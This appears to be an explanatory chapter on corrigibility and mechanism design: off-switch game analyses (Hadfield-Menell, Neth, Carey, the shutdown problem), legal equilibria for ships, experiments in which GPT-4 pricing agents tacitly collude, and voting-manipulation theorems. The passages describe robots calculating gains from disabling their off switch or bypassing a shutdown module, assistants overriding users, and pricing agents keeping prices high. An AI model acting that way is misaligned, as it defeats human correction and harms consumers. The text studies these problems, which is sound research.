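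The result holds only if the owner's decision is connected to the value of the action. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whether or not the boxes were rubbish, waiting for it would give the robot no information, and the robot would do at least as well by choosing for itself. The robot must also be uncertain about its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that an agent that treats its goal as settled would see human intervention only as interference.

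### People who make mistakes

If the owner gives the wrong answer at rate e, whichever answer is right, deferring yields 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10, or 6 − 10e. Acting yields 2, so deferring is better only when e is below 0.4. For a robot that would otherwise act, the general threshold is L/(G + L). When the possible gain and loss are equally large, as here, this threshold equals the robot's estimate of the probability that the action is bad, so the robot defers only to people who make mistakes less often than it expects to by acting alone. If it were 99% sure that the boxes were rubbish, it would ignore anyone with an error rate above 1%.

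Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes wrong. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. For their main calculations they use a model in which the person lets an action of value U proceed with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

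σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × Pr(correction).

The slope measures how much the probability of approval rises as the action becomes more valuable. A correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's approval closely tracks the value of the action. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if corrections came at random.

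This model assumes people are most reliable when the stakes are highest. With β = 10, the owner errs 27% of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, but about once in 22,000 times when it is worth 100 or −100. The toddler doesn't fit that pattern, and neither does an adult who must approve a complicated and dangerous plan in a hurry.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions of a normal distribution and this model of error. They show that, for any belief and any pattern of human error, only five numbers matter: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each case.

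The robot's incentive to defer is a poor measure of how much protection its owner provides, because it also depends on how often the owner blocks good actions. Let r be the probability that the owner approves a good action and s the probability that the owner stops a bad one. In the boxes example, deferring is worth 6r − 4(1 − s). It beats acting when 4s is greater than 6(1 − r), meaning that the owner prevents more harm than the benefit they block. An owner who approves everything has r = 1 and s = 0, so deferring is worth 2, the same as acting. The robot has no reason to bypass this owner, even though the owner provides no protection. If a cautious owner stops every bad action but also blocks 70% of good ones, deferring is worth only 1.8, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch.

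After these corrections, the robot still defers when its five estimates satisfy the inequality, but someone has to supply the estimates. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) presents a framework for several agents, with a special case in which the person acts rationally with a given probability. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot learns about the person's tastes and degree of rationality from a set of their recorded preferences, instead of relying on a fixed guess, before it decides whether to defer. However, the model assumes that both sides know the game's parameters, including the range of people the robot might be dealing with.

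A designer could try to encourage deference by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.6 that the boxes are rubbish, but the designer programs in 0.5. The robot then defers to anyone who errs less than half the time. If its owner errs 45% of the time, deferring yields 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 on average, when acting would have yielded 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot generates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that the loss from exaggerating its uncertainty grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

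They also point out that the person is the robot's only source of information in their game. Suppose the robot could instead consult an inventory that is wrong 10% of the time, while the owner is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent. Following the inventory yields 5 and deferring to the owner yields 4. Even after reading the inventory, the robot would gain nothing by asking the owner. By its own calculation, the robot would do better if it disabled the switch and followed the inventory than if it deferred.

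### Neth's objections

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why a robot might not defer to people even if it is designed to be uncertain about their preferences. One is that it might not value learning. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse free information because the information could be misleading. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also refuse it. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine could at best approximate it. Neth argues that an agent that gives any probability to updating incorrectly will in some situations maximise expected utility by rejecting information.

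A robot that followed the Wald criterion would be an extreme example of a cautious agent that won't defer. If the owner might wrongly approve, the worst result of deferring is −10, while the worst result of switching off is 0. The robot would therefore switch itself off and never clear a box, although it would never disable the switch.

The other objection concerns agents that do value learning but aren't certain they will learn a person's true preferences. People mishear, lie and deceive themselves. Neth adapts an example by Stuart Russell, a co-inventor of the off-switch game, in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answers are always accurate. If her answers mislead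 Rob at rate e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so he does better to book without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%.

Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice, but an agent can value information and still disregard a refusal. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

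One reply is that Rob ought to overrule Alice if her answers are unreliable. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that an agent acting on an imperfectly rational person's underlying preferences can serve that person better than one that follows literal instructions. Neth accepts that Rob is behaving rationally given his initial beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong. In the boxes example, suppose the owner, whose answers are wrong 10% of the time, says no. A robot that began with a probability of 0.6 that the boxes were rubbish lowers it to 0.14 and stops, while one that began at 0.95 lowers it to 0.68 and clears them anyway. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly in advance. If designers must instead get the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences right, they still face the same kind of problem.

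Another reply is that failures to defer might be rare. Neth answers that a single failure could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, and that misleading signals are too common for anyone to assume that failures will be rare. Programming a robot to ignore the possibility of misleading answers would give it an inaccurate model of people and make it do badly at many other tasks.

Neth draws a general dilemma from this. Strong assumptions about an agent allow interesting proofs but may be false of real machines, while weak assumptions cover more machines but prove little. He allows that assumptions of the right strength may exist, though nobody has found them yet. His objections leave only a conditional result, that a robot maximising expected utility will defer whenever its estimate of the human error rate is below the threshold. The threshold approaches zero as the robot becomes more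 confident.

### Private information

In the original game, the owner knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the person perfectly rational and the payoff shared. In its main example, an assistant has obtained code to delete a user's files. The user knows which operating system version the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code has a payoff of 0, and running it has the following payoffs.

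| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user cannot tell which type of code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and to approve on version 2.0, where the average is 2. This yields (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, the user's best policy stays the same and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other pair of policies does as well, so an assistant that best serves this rational user's interests acts without asking her half the time.

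The assistant could instead tell the user which type of code it has. She would then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that full communication by the assistant always makes this possible. They also construct games in which letting the assistant send one more message, but not communicate fully, makes it defer less.

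Giving the user more information can have the same effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always defers if the user knows only the first digit of the version number. If she knows the full number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. A designer who judged the system only by how often it deferred would therefore prefer to give the user less information.

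The original result holds in a more general form. If the assistant's observations add nothing to what the person already knows, there is an optimal policy in which the assistant always defers, even if the person doesn't know everything. But if the person's observations add nothing to what the assistant knows, there is an optimal policy in which the assistant never defers. Garber and colleagues explain that the second case should worry a designer even though the assistant is maximising the shared payoff, because that payoff may not capture everything the person cares about.

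Their model also assumes that asking never reduces the payoff. In the boxes example, an answer from an owner who makes no errors is worth 4 to the robot, so it would still ask if the interruption reduced the payoff by 3. In the hotel example, an accurate answer is worth only 0.5, so Rob would not ask if taking up Alice's time reduced the payoff by more than that.

### Errors in the robot's model

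All of these calculations use the robot's own model of what people might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when that model contains a programming error. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game.) In one example, a system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. In one system out of ten, a sign error turns the −50 into 54. A faulty system takes the risky option whatever the person recommends and ignores an instruction to shut down, because it always calculates that the risky option is better. In 5% of all cases this leads to a loss of 50. Even if every other case yielded the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

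The off-switch theorem does not apply to the faulty system, because its beliefs about people's preferences exclude the truth and no amount of evidence will correct them. Carey argues more broadly that people most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake. An incentive to obey that depends on the designers having made no such mistakes therefore cannot replace a working switch.

Milli and colleagues propose that the robot follow orders for a trial period and keep deferring if its model predicts those orders badly. Carey replies that some errors would pass this check. Suppose the robot's software treats two different actions as the same one, and the person always orders the better of the two. The robot's predictions would appear perfect, but once the trial ended it could take the worse action indefinitely.

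Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown instructions works better in Carey's example. The person orders the safe option and shuts down any system that starts on the risky one. Working systems then yield 1 and faulty ones yield 0, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty system can find a route to the risky option that bypasses the point where the person can shut it down, it will take it, and the average becomes negative again.

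Rewarding the system for accepting shutdown creates other problems. If the reward is large enough, even a working system shuts down and produces nothing. If the reward only matches what the system would have earned by continuing, the system will avoid the switch for any small gain, such as reusing the switch's parts. *The shutdown problem* (2024) generalizes the difficulty with three theorems, which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they lose something by doing so.

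Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify and that can override the rest of the system even if the system's beliefs and rewards are badly wrong. The system should also have no incentive to remove or damage the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Engineers can check the module's code without knowing anyone's preferences. It is harder to establish that the rest of the system has no reason to get around the module, because that depends on how the system calculates its rewards, and the error in Carey's example was in that calculation.

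## Designing conduct among several agents: lawful equilibria and collusion

Machines with different owners may share a waterway or a market. Nobody controls all of them, but a regulator can try to make each machine's best reply to the others a lawful one. Their conduct would then be lawful in every equilibrium.

The simplest approach is to ban some actions. Suppose three factories must each dump waste into a river once every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. A law could ban the first factory from dumping on day 1, the second on day 2 and the third on day 3. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, call such a law useful, because the fish survive if everyone obeys it. They also study "gap-free" laws, which ensure only that someone is responsible if the fish die. Banning the first factory from dumping on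 day 1 is enough to achieve this. If all three dump on day 1, the first factory has broken the law. If all three dump on day 2 or day 3, the second and third factories are responsible, because either could have saved the fish by dumping on day 1.

Neither law gives a factory a reason to obey. Shi and Naumov leave incentives out of their model, so a factory that would save money by dumping on a banned day might well do so. To show that lawful conduct is an equilibrium, a designer also has to specify what the parties want.

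### Duties that the law leaves unranked

*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) builds the law into the parties' preferences and applies the method to ships. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGS) set out duties between pairs of vessels. Suppose one vessel is overtaking a ship while another is crossing from the right. The ship must hold its course and speed for the first vessel and turn right for the second, but it cannot do both. Avoiding a collision takes priority over both duties, but neither duty takes priority over the other.

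A weighted sum would force the designer to invent an exchange rate between the two duties, and a strict ranking would need an order that the law does not supply. Lercher and colleagues instead use a posetal game, in which each player has several scores and only a partial order of importance among them. ("Poset" is short for "partially ordered set".) They build the game in four steps:

1. The regulator writes a guideline that ranks types of legal concern. For ships, avoiding collisions comes first. Giving way and holding course come below it, with no ranking between them.
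2. For each encounter, software lists the rules that a ship must follow towards every other ship. The ship scores 0 on a rule if it complies and a negative number if it doesn't, with worse violations scoring lower. A ship that meets two others has six scores.
3. The software arranges these scores in the guideline's order, so the regulator doesn't need to write a separate ranking for every possible encounter.
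4. The ship compares its possible routes. One route is at least as good as another if, for every score on which it does worse, it does better on some more important score.

Suppose the ship has four routes, with the scores below. The table leaves out rules that all four routes satisfy.

| Route | Avoiding a collision | Giving way | Holding course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | −8 | −5 | 0 |
| Slight right turn | 0 | −2 | −1 |
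| Full right turn | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Left turn | 0 | −4 | −3 |

Going straight on is the worst route because it causes a collision. The left turn is worse than either right turn. Each right turn comes closer to fulfilling a different duty, so neither is better than the other and both are lawful best replies. Lercher and colleagues call conduct legal when every ship breaks the law as little as it can, given what the others do.

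### Private aims below the law

Each ship's owner also has private aims, such as a short route. Owners may rank these aims below all the legal scores, so that the aims matter only when routes have identical legal scores. Owners may also rank two duties that the law leaves unranked, or combine them in a formula that rises when either score improves. Each change is a refinement, meaning that any route that was strictly better than another before the change is still strictly better after it.

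Refinements preserve legality because a route that is strictly better on the legal scores remains strictly better after any refinement. If a ship's route is not a lawful best reply, the ship would gain by switching to a better one, so the original combination of routes is not an equilibrium of the refined game. Every equilibrium of the game with private aims is therefore also an equilibrium of the game with legal scores alone, though refinements can remove some equilibria.

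This avoids the main weakness of expressing a requirement as a payoff. A more urgent parcel raised the collision risk that a delivery robot would accept, but no cargo is valuable enough to change a ship's legal ranking. The method also partly solves the problem that ties are rare under strict priorities. Every route that complies with a rule scores 0 on it, whatever the margin, so lawful routes often tie and the ship can take the shortest. When some violation is unavoidable, ties become rare again, and a ship may take a much longer route to reduce the violation slightly.

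Refinement can also remove every equilibrium. Suppose ships A and B can each use either of two lanes, and the law has no preference between them. All four combinations are lawful equilibria. If A's owner then wants to follow B to save fuel, while B's owner wants a lane to itself, one owner would rather switch lanes in every combination. No equilibrium remains, so the theorem is still true but can no longer be used to predict what the ships will do.

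### Belief play

The opposite problem is having several equilibria, because the ships must then agree on one. Lercher and colleagues assume that the law supplies a public score for choosing among them. In their tests, the score ranks equilibria first by lowest total severity of collisions and then by highest total compliance with the other duties.

The ships also have to find the equilibria without disclosing their private aims. In a procedure called belief play, each ship uses its own true preferences and a cautious belief about everyone else's. The belief may leave out some of another ship's aims, but it must not include a priority that the other ship lacks. The safest belief is that the others care only about the law. Each ship calculates the equilibria of the game as it sees it and broadcasts the list. The ships then keep only the combinations that appear on every list.

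Suppose the first ship lists combinations P, Q and R, the second lists Q, R and S, and the third lists all four. The true equilibria are Q and R, the combinations on all three lists. Leaving out another ship's aims can add false equilibria to a list but can't remove true ones. Each false equilibrium is missing from at least one list, because some ship would gain by changing its own route and, knowing its own aims, would not list that combination.

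The result depends on the ships listing plans honestly. If the public score favours Q but the second ship prefers R, it can leave Q off its list and get R. The outcome is still lawful, but no longer the best by the public score. The lists also reveal something about each owner's aims, since they show which plans the ship would accept.

### Seven simulated encounters

Lercher and colleagues tested the method in simulation on seven encounters with two to four vessels. Each vessel committed in advance to a complete route from a finite list, and the software checked every combination of routes, 164,934 of them in the largest encounter. In one encounter, each of three ships had to give way to one neighbour and hold course for the other. The law alone allowed 102 equilibria, and adding private aims reduced these to 17. The number fell to 11 when one ship also ranked giving way above holding course,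 and to 6 when another adopted the opposite ranking.

No ships collided in the equilibria that the public score selected, but ships broke rules 13 times across five of the encounters. In the encounter based on the ship with conflicting duties, every vessel that had to give way did so, but two vessels broke a duty to hold course. Lercher and colleagues checked each violation by trying every other route for the vessel that broke the rule while keeping the other vessels' routes fixed. They classed a violation as unsatisfiable if no route complied with the rule. All 13 violations were forced, meaning that every route that improved compliance with the rule worsened compliance with another rule of higher or unranked priority.

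This perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because it follows from the definition of equilibrium. If a ship could comply better with one rule by complying less well only with less important ones, its current route would not be a best reply. The audit is still useful because it gives a reason for each violation and would reveal a ship that had not followed its equilibrium strategy. But "forced" means only that the ship could not have done better by changing its own route, so two ships might both have complied if they had changed course together.

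To test whether an auditor could identify rule-breakers, Lercher and colleagues had one vessel ignore the law and head straight for its goal at full speed while the others responded lawfully. The auditor checks whether the vessel's route was a lawful best reply to the others' routes, which requires only public information. This check flagged the vessel in three of four cases. In the fourth, the vessel had the right to hold its course, so heading straight for its goal was lawful, but by refusing to adapt it could still push the others towards the equilibrium it preferred. The abstract's claim that the check identified defectors in all tested cases is therefore true only if this vessel doesn't count as a defector.

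Belief play always found the best equilibrium, but it needed up to 271 messages per encounter. In a best-reply protocol, the ships pass a plan around and each replaces its own route with a best reply until no ship can do better by changing its route. This took fewer messages, 11 to 18 on average, but in one encounter the best of 20 attempts was slightly worse than the equilibrium belief play found. Lercher and colleagues have not proved that the best-reply protocol always settles on a plan.

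### What the legality proof needs

The proof assumes that every ship uses the same guideline. If two manufacturers read an ambiguous rule differently, each ship could be lawful under its own manufacturer's reading while the pair is not in equilibrium under either reading. The proof also covers changes a regulator makes to the guideline, but only if they add detail. If a new law reverses an old priority, conduct that was unlawful may become an equilibrium.

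It also depends on the scores. In the tests, a collision occurs when two vessels come within a set distance of each other, and its severity is their greatest relative speed while they are that close. A ship that passes one metre beyond that distance scores 0, the same as one that passes a kilometre away. A score that matches no concern in the guideline drops out of the preferences. If the guideline's author forgot about swimmers, for example, the ships would have no legal reason to avoid them.

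Finally, the owners must rank their private aims below the law. The audit can detect some owners who don't, but only after they have acted, and the proof includes no penalty. Lercher and colleagues also note that the audit's result depends on the list of routes, since a longer list might include a route that complies with a rule the ship seemed unable to satisfy.

### Repeated play and the folk theorem

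The ships in these tests met only once. When parties meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the others for what they did before, and this creates many more equilibria. Suppose two parties each choose between restraint and exploitation, with the payoffs below.

| | B restrains itself | B exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A exploits** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, exploiting is the dominant strategy for both, although both would be better off with mutual restraint. Suppose they play indefinitely and value each round at δ times the one before, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. Each threatens to exploit forever if the other ever does. Restraint is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A party that exploits gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Restraint is at least as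 good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.8, restraint is worth 15 and exploitation 9. At δ = 0.4, they are worth 5 and about 5.7. The threat is credible because, once both are exploiting, neither gains by stopping alone.

This equilibrium protects the fish when restraint means fishing fleets limiting their catch, but it sustains a cartel when restraint means shops keeping prices high. The table leaves out the shops' customers, so we cannot tell the two cases apart from the payoffs.

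The folk theorem generalises this result. It covers any average payoffs that the players could achieve by some pattern of play and that give each player more than the others could hold it down to. If the players are patient enough and can observe one another's moves, some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game produces those payoffs. In the example, each player needs more than 1. The parties could alternate between mutual restraint and rounds in which only A exploits, which would give A about 4 per round and B about 1.5. The threat of permanent retaliation sustains this unequal pattern once δ reaches about 0.85. Both parties exploiting in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. We can therefore infer very little about how agents will behave from a proof that they will reach some equilibrium.

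### Experiments with pricing agents

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing programs would learn on their own to keep prices high. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps updating its estimate of the long-run profit from each action in each situation. Without communicating, they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. They punished price cuts for a limited period, then gradually returned to high prices. The result held with unequal costs or demand, different numbers of firms and several forms of uncertainty.

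Sceptics doubted that firms would use such programs, because Q-learning needs long and costly training and competitors can exploit the trained program. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) gives these barriers as the reason for testing large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions without further training.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran that test in a market closely modelled on Calvano's. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. If they competed only once, each would charge 1.47 in equilibrium and earn 22.29. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 from each firm. A firm that undercut a rival charging 1.92 could earn about 41 for one period, so the threat of permanent retaliation would sustain the monopoly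 price at any discount factor above about 0.39.

GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, set each firm's price for 300 periods. In each period, the agent received its cost, both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation, and the agents could communicate only through prices. One version of the instructions included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, while the other included a statement that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times.

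Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the warning about profitability, profits were close to the monopoly level and some prices were above the monopoly price. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods for the other GPT-4 version and for two later variants.

| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| One-period equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | 1.689 | 28.617 |
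| GPT-4, also told that earlier profit is better | 1.685 | 28.252 |
| GPT-5.2, warned about profitability | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.75 |

Fish and colleagues ran the GPT-5.2 version in February 2026 to check whether a newer model behaved differently. They also found high prices when demand varied at random and when one firm's product was better. In repeated auctions, agents reminded that lower bids bring higher profits earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that higher bids win more often. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of several goods to sell and divided the market between them.

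### Caution or retaliation?

High prices alone do not show that the agents were following the strategy in the folk theorem, so Fish and colleagues looked for evidence in the agents' written plans. They returned to early points in completed runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set the price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Inserting a sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered them by 0.038. Concern about price wars in an agent's plans therefore affects its prices, though by a small amount.

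The agents also tended to follow their competitor's price changes. Among agents warned about profitability, a competitor's price cut of 0.10 was associated with a cut of about 0.01 in the next period. Fish and colleagues interpret this as consistent with rewards and punishments. But the response is far milder than permanent retaliation, and it doesn't show that undercutting would have been unprofitable. When they paired agents given different versions of the instructions, the one told that lower prices increase sales charged less and earned more than its rival.

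The high prices may therefore result more from the agents' caution than from a stable equilibrium. If so, a firm with a more aggressive agent could bring prices down by undercutting its rivals. But if retaliation does make undercutting unprofitable, that agent would lose money, and lowering prices would require changing the incentives.

### From the laboratory to the market

A simple simulated market with two firms favours collusion. Suppose n firms sell identical products and any one can take the whole market by undercutting slightly, after which a price war eliminates all profit. A cartel can then last only if δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. Collusion is also harder when cheating is hidden. If each party in the prisoner's dilemma noticed exploitation only after two rounds, restraint would require δ of about 0.71 instead of 0.5. The agents in the experiment saw every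 price immediately. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market omits many real complications and that they tested only one length of run.

They still think that language models make the danger more realistic, because the models need no special training and work in many settings. They report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents that had other ways to communicate used them to collude, so laboratory experiments that ban communication may understate the risk.

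Researchers have not settled how serious the risk of collusion between AI agents is. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites both work on the fragility of such collusion and a position paper arguing that the risk justifies certifying agents before they make market decisions. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in an article on algorithmic pricing, call collusion a real risk but say its seriousness is still hard to assess. The laboratory results show that agents can keep prices high without being told to collude, but not how often they do so in real markets or how much it costs customers.

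### Instructions, monitoring and fines

The easiest remedy is to change an agent's instructions. Telling GPT-4 that lower prices sell more units reduced prices, but they remained well above the competitive level. In 2025, Fish and colleagues added an instruction that earlier profit is preferable to later profit, because in theory impatience makes collusion harder to sustain. Prices barely changed, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. However, the instruction did not specify how impatient to be. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 also prefers earlier profit, and in this market a discount factor above about 0.39 is enough to sustain the monopoly price.

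Monitoring what agents write is difficult. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans mentioned a price war, so a search for the phrase would miss most of the reasoning behind high prices. Asking the model is also unreliable. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude, it said it would not. An auditor can look for suspicious pricing patterns, but high prices may also reflect high costs.

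A fine changes the incentives directly. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the authority fines both shops when it catches them keeping prices high, and let f be the expected fine per shop per round. Each shop's payoff from colluding falls from 3 to 3 − f, and the cartel now requires δ ≥ (2 + f)/4. An expected fine of 1 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, and a fine of 2 or more prevents the cartel at any discount factor below 1. If an audit catches the shops in one round out of ten, each fine must be at least 20 to have that effect. This assumes that the auditor never mistakes a lawful price for a collusive one. If the auditor fined honest shops as often as it caught cartels, both would face the same expected fine, and the fine would give shops no reason to avoid collusion.

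A fine also needs a legal basis. *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) warns that firms could collude lawfully by delegating prices to algorithms that learn to collude without human oversight or even knowledge, and calls for a change in policy. Until the law covers such conduct, an audit like the one for ships would pass it, because the guideline would contain no rule against it. Fish and colleagues point out that the merchants may all have acted in good faith. Shi and Naumov's definition would still make both shops responsible for a high-price outcome, since either could have prevented it by charging less. Some enforcers take a similarly strict view of companies. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

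## What no mechanism can deliver

Fines respond to what the parties do. Many mechanisms respond instead to what participants report, and the reports may be false.

Suppose five people choose among options A, B and C by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives 2 points to the first option on each ballot, 1 to the second and 0 to the last. The option with the most points wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. Three people's true ranking is A, B, C, and the other two rank B, C, A.

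| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| One of the three reports A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 3 | A |
| All three report A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |
| All three report A, C, B and the other two report C, B, A | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |

A single false report changes the winner from B to A, which the liar prefers. If all three lie and the other two lie in response, C wins, although all five people prefer B to C.

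### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A designer might hope to find a voting rule without this weakness. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost none exists. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives a precise statement. If a rule uses people's rankings to select a single option, without any element of chance, then at least one of the following is true:

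- The rule is manipulable, meaning that for some set of rankings someone gains by misreporting.
- The rule is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed person always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes.
- No more than two options can ever win.

The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order, and it holds whether or not ballots allow ties. Under the Borda count, any of the three options can win and nobody is a dictator, so the theorem implies that the rule can be manipulated.

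Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg devised a proof that is easy to follow for two people, Kim and Lee, who never rank two options equally. It applies to any strategyproof rule under which at least three options can win. Once Kim has reported, Lee's menu is the set of options that Lee can still obtain by choosing what to report.

1. Lee always gets the option on his menu that he ranks highest. Otherwise he could gain by sending whichever report obtains it. The same holds for Kim, given Lee's report.
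2. Kim's favourite, say A, is always on Lee's menu. Since A can win, some pair of reports selects it. If Lee sends his report from that pair, A is on Kim's menu, and by step 1 she gets it by being honest.
3. Lee's menu depends only on Kim's favourite. Suppose two rankings both put A first, but C is on Lee's menu after one and not after the other. If Lee ranks C first and A second, one ranking leads to C and the other to A. If the ranking that leads to C is Kim's true one, she gains by reporting the other.
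4. When Kim's favourite is A, Lee's menu is either A alone or every possible outcome. Suppose it contained B but not C. Let Kim rank A first and C above B, and let Lee rank C first and B second. Honesty then leads to B. If Kim claimed that C was her favourite, C would be on the menu and Lee would get it. Kim prefers C to B, so she would gain by lying.
5. The menu is of the same type whatever Kim's favourite is. Suppose it contained only A when her favourite was A, but everything when her favourite was B. If Kim ranks B, A, C and Lee ranks C first, honesty leads to C. By claiming that A is her favourite, Kim gets A instead, which she prefers.

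Kim is a dictator if Lee's menu only ever contains Kim's favourite, and Lee is a dictator if it always contains every possible outcome. Steps 4 and 5 need a third option, so the theorem does not apply to a majority vote between two options. The proof extends to any number of people by induction.

### Other ballots and lotteries

A mechanism can use scores or bids instead of rankings, or hold several rounds. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, covers all of these with a theorem about game forms, which are mechanisms considered apart from anyone's payoffs. A game form with at least three possible outcomes and no dictator cannot guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever their preferences.

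In approval voting, for example, each person approves as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. Suppose a voter ranks A, B, C, there are two other voters, and ties again go to the earlier letter. If one of the others approves only B and the other approves only C, she does best to approve A alone, and A wins the tie. But if one approves both B and C while the other approves only C, approving A alone lets C win, so she needs to approve B as well. Neither ballot misstates her preferences, but she has to guess how the others will vote to choose between them.

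Adding chance helps only a little. Gibbard's 1977 paper considers rules that turn rankings without ties into a probability for each option. Such a rule is strategyproof if an honest ranking maximises a person's expected utility, whatever the strength of their preferences. Every strategyproof rule is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either ignores all ballots except one person's or allows only two fixed options to win.

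For example, the operator could draw one ballot at random and select its first choice. In the Borda example, A would win with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. Or the operator could draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them, in which case A would win with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. Nobody would have a reason to lie under either rule, but Gibbard calls both unattractive. The second can select an option that everyone thinks is worse than another. If three people rank B, C, A and two rank A, B, C, and the draw is A and C, then C wins by 3 to 2, although all five prefer B to C.

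With three or more options, the only strategyproof rules that never choose an option when everyone prefers another are random dictatorships, which pick one person at random to decide. Even these can miss a compromise. Suppose one person values A, B and C at 10, 8 and 0, and another values them at 0, 8 and 10. Picking either person with equal probability gives each an average of 5, while choosing B would give each 8. If the designer also requires that no other lottery be better for everyone, only an ordinary dictatorship remains, in which the same person always decides.

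### Arrow's theorem

People often confuse these results with the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow's theorem is about methods for combining individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. It shows that only a dictatorial method can satisfy both of these conditions for all possible rankings:

- If everyone ranks X above Y, the collective ranking does too.
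- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two options against each other. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow's theorem would apply even if the operator already knew everyone's true preferences, so it does not depend on incentives. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would not matter in that case, because nobody would need to report their preferences.

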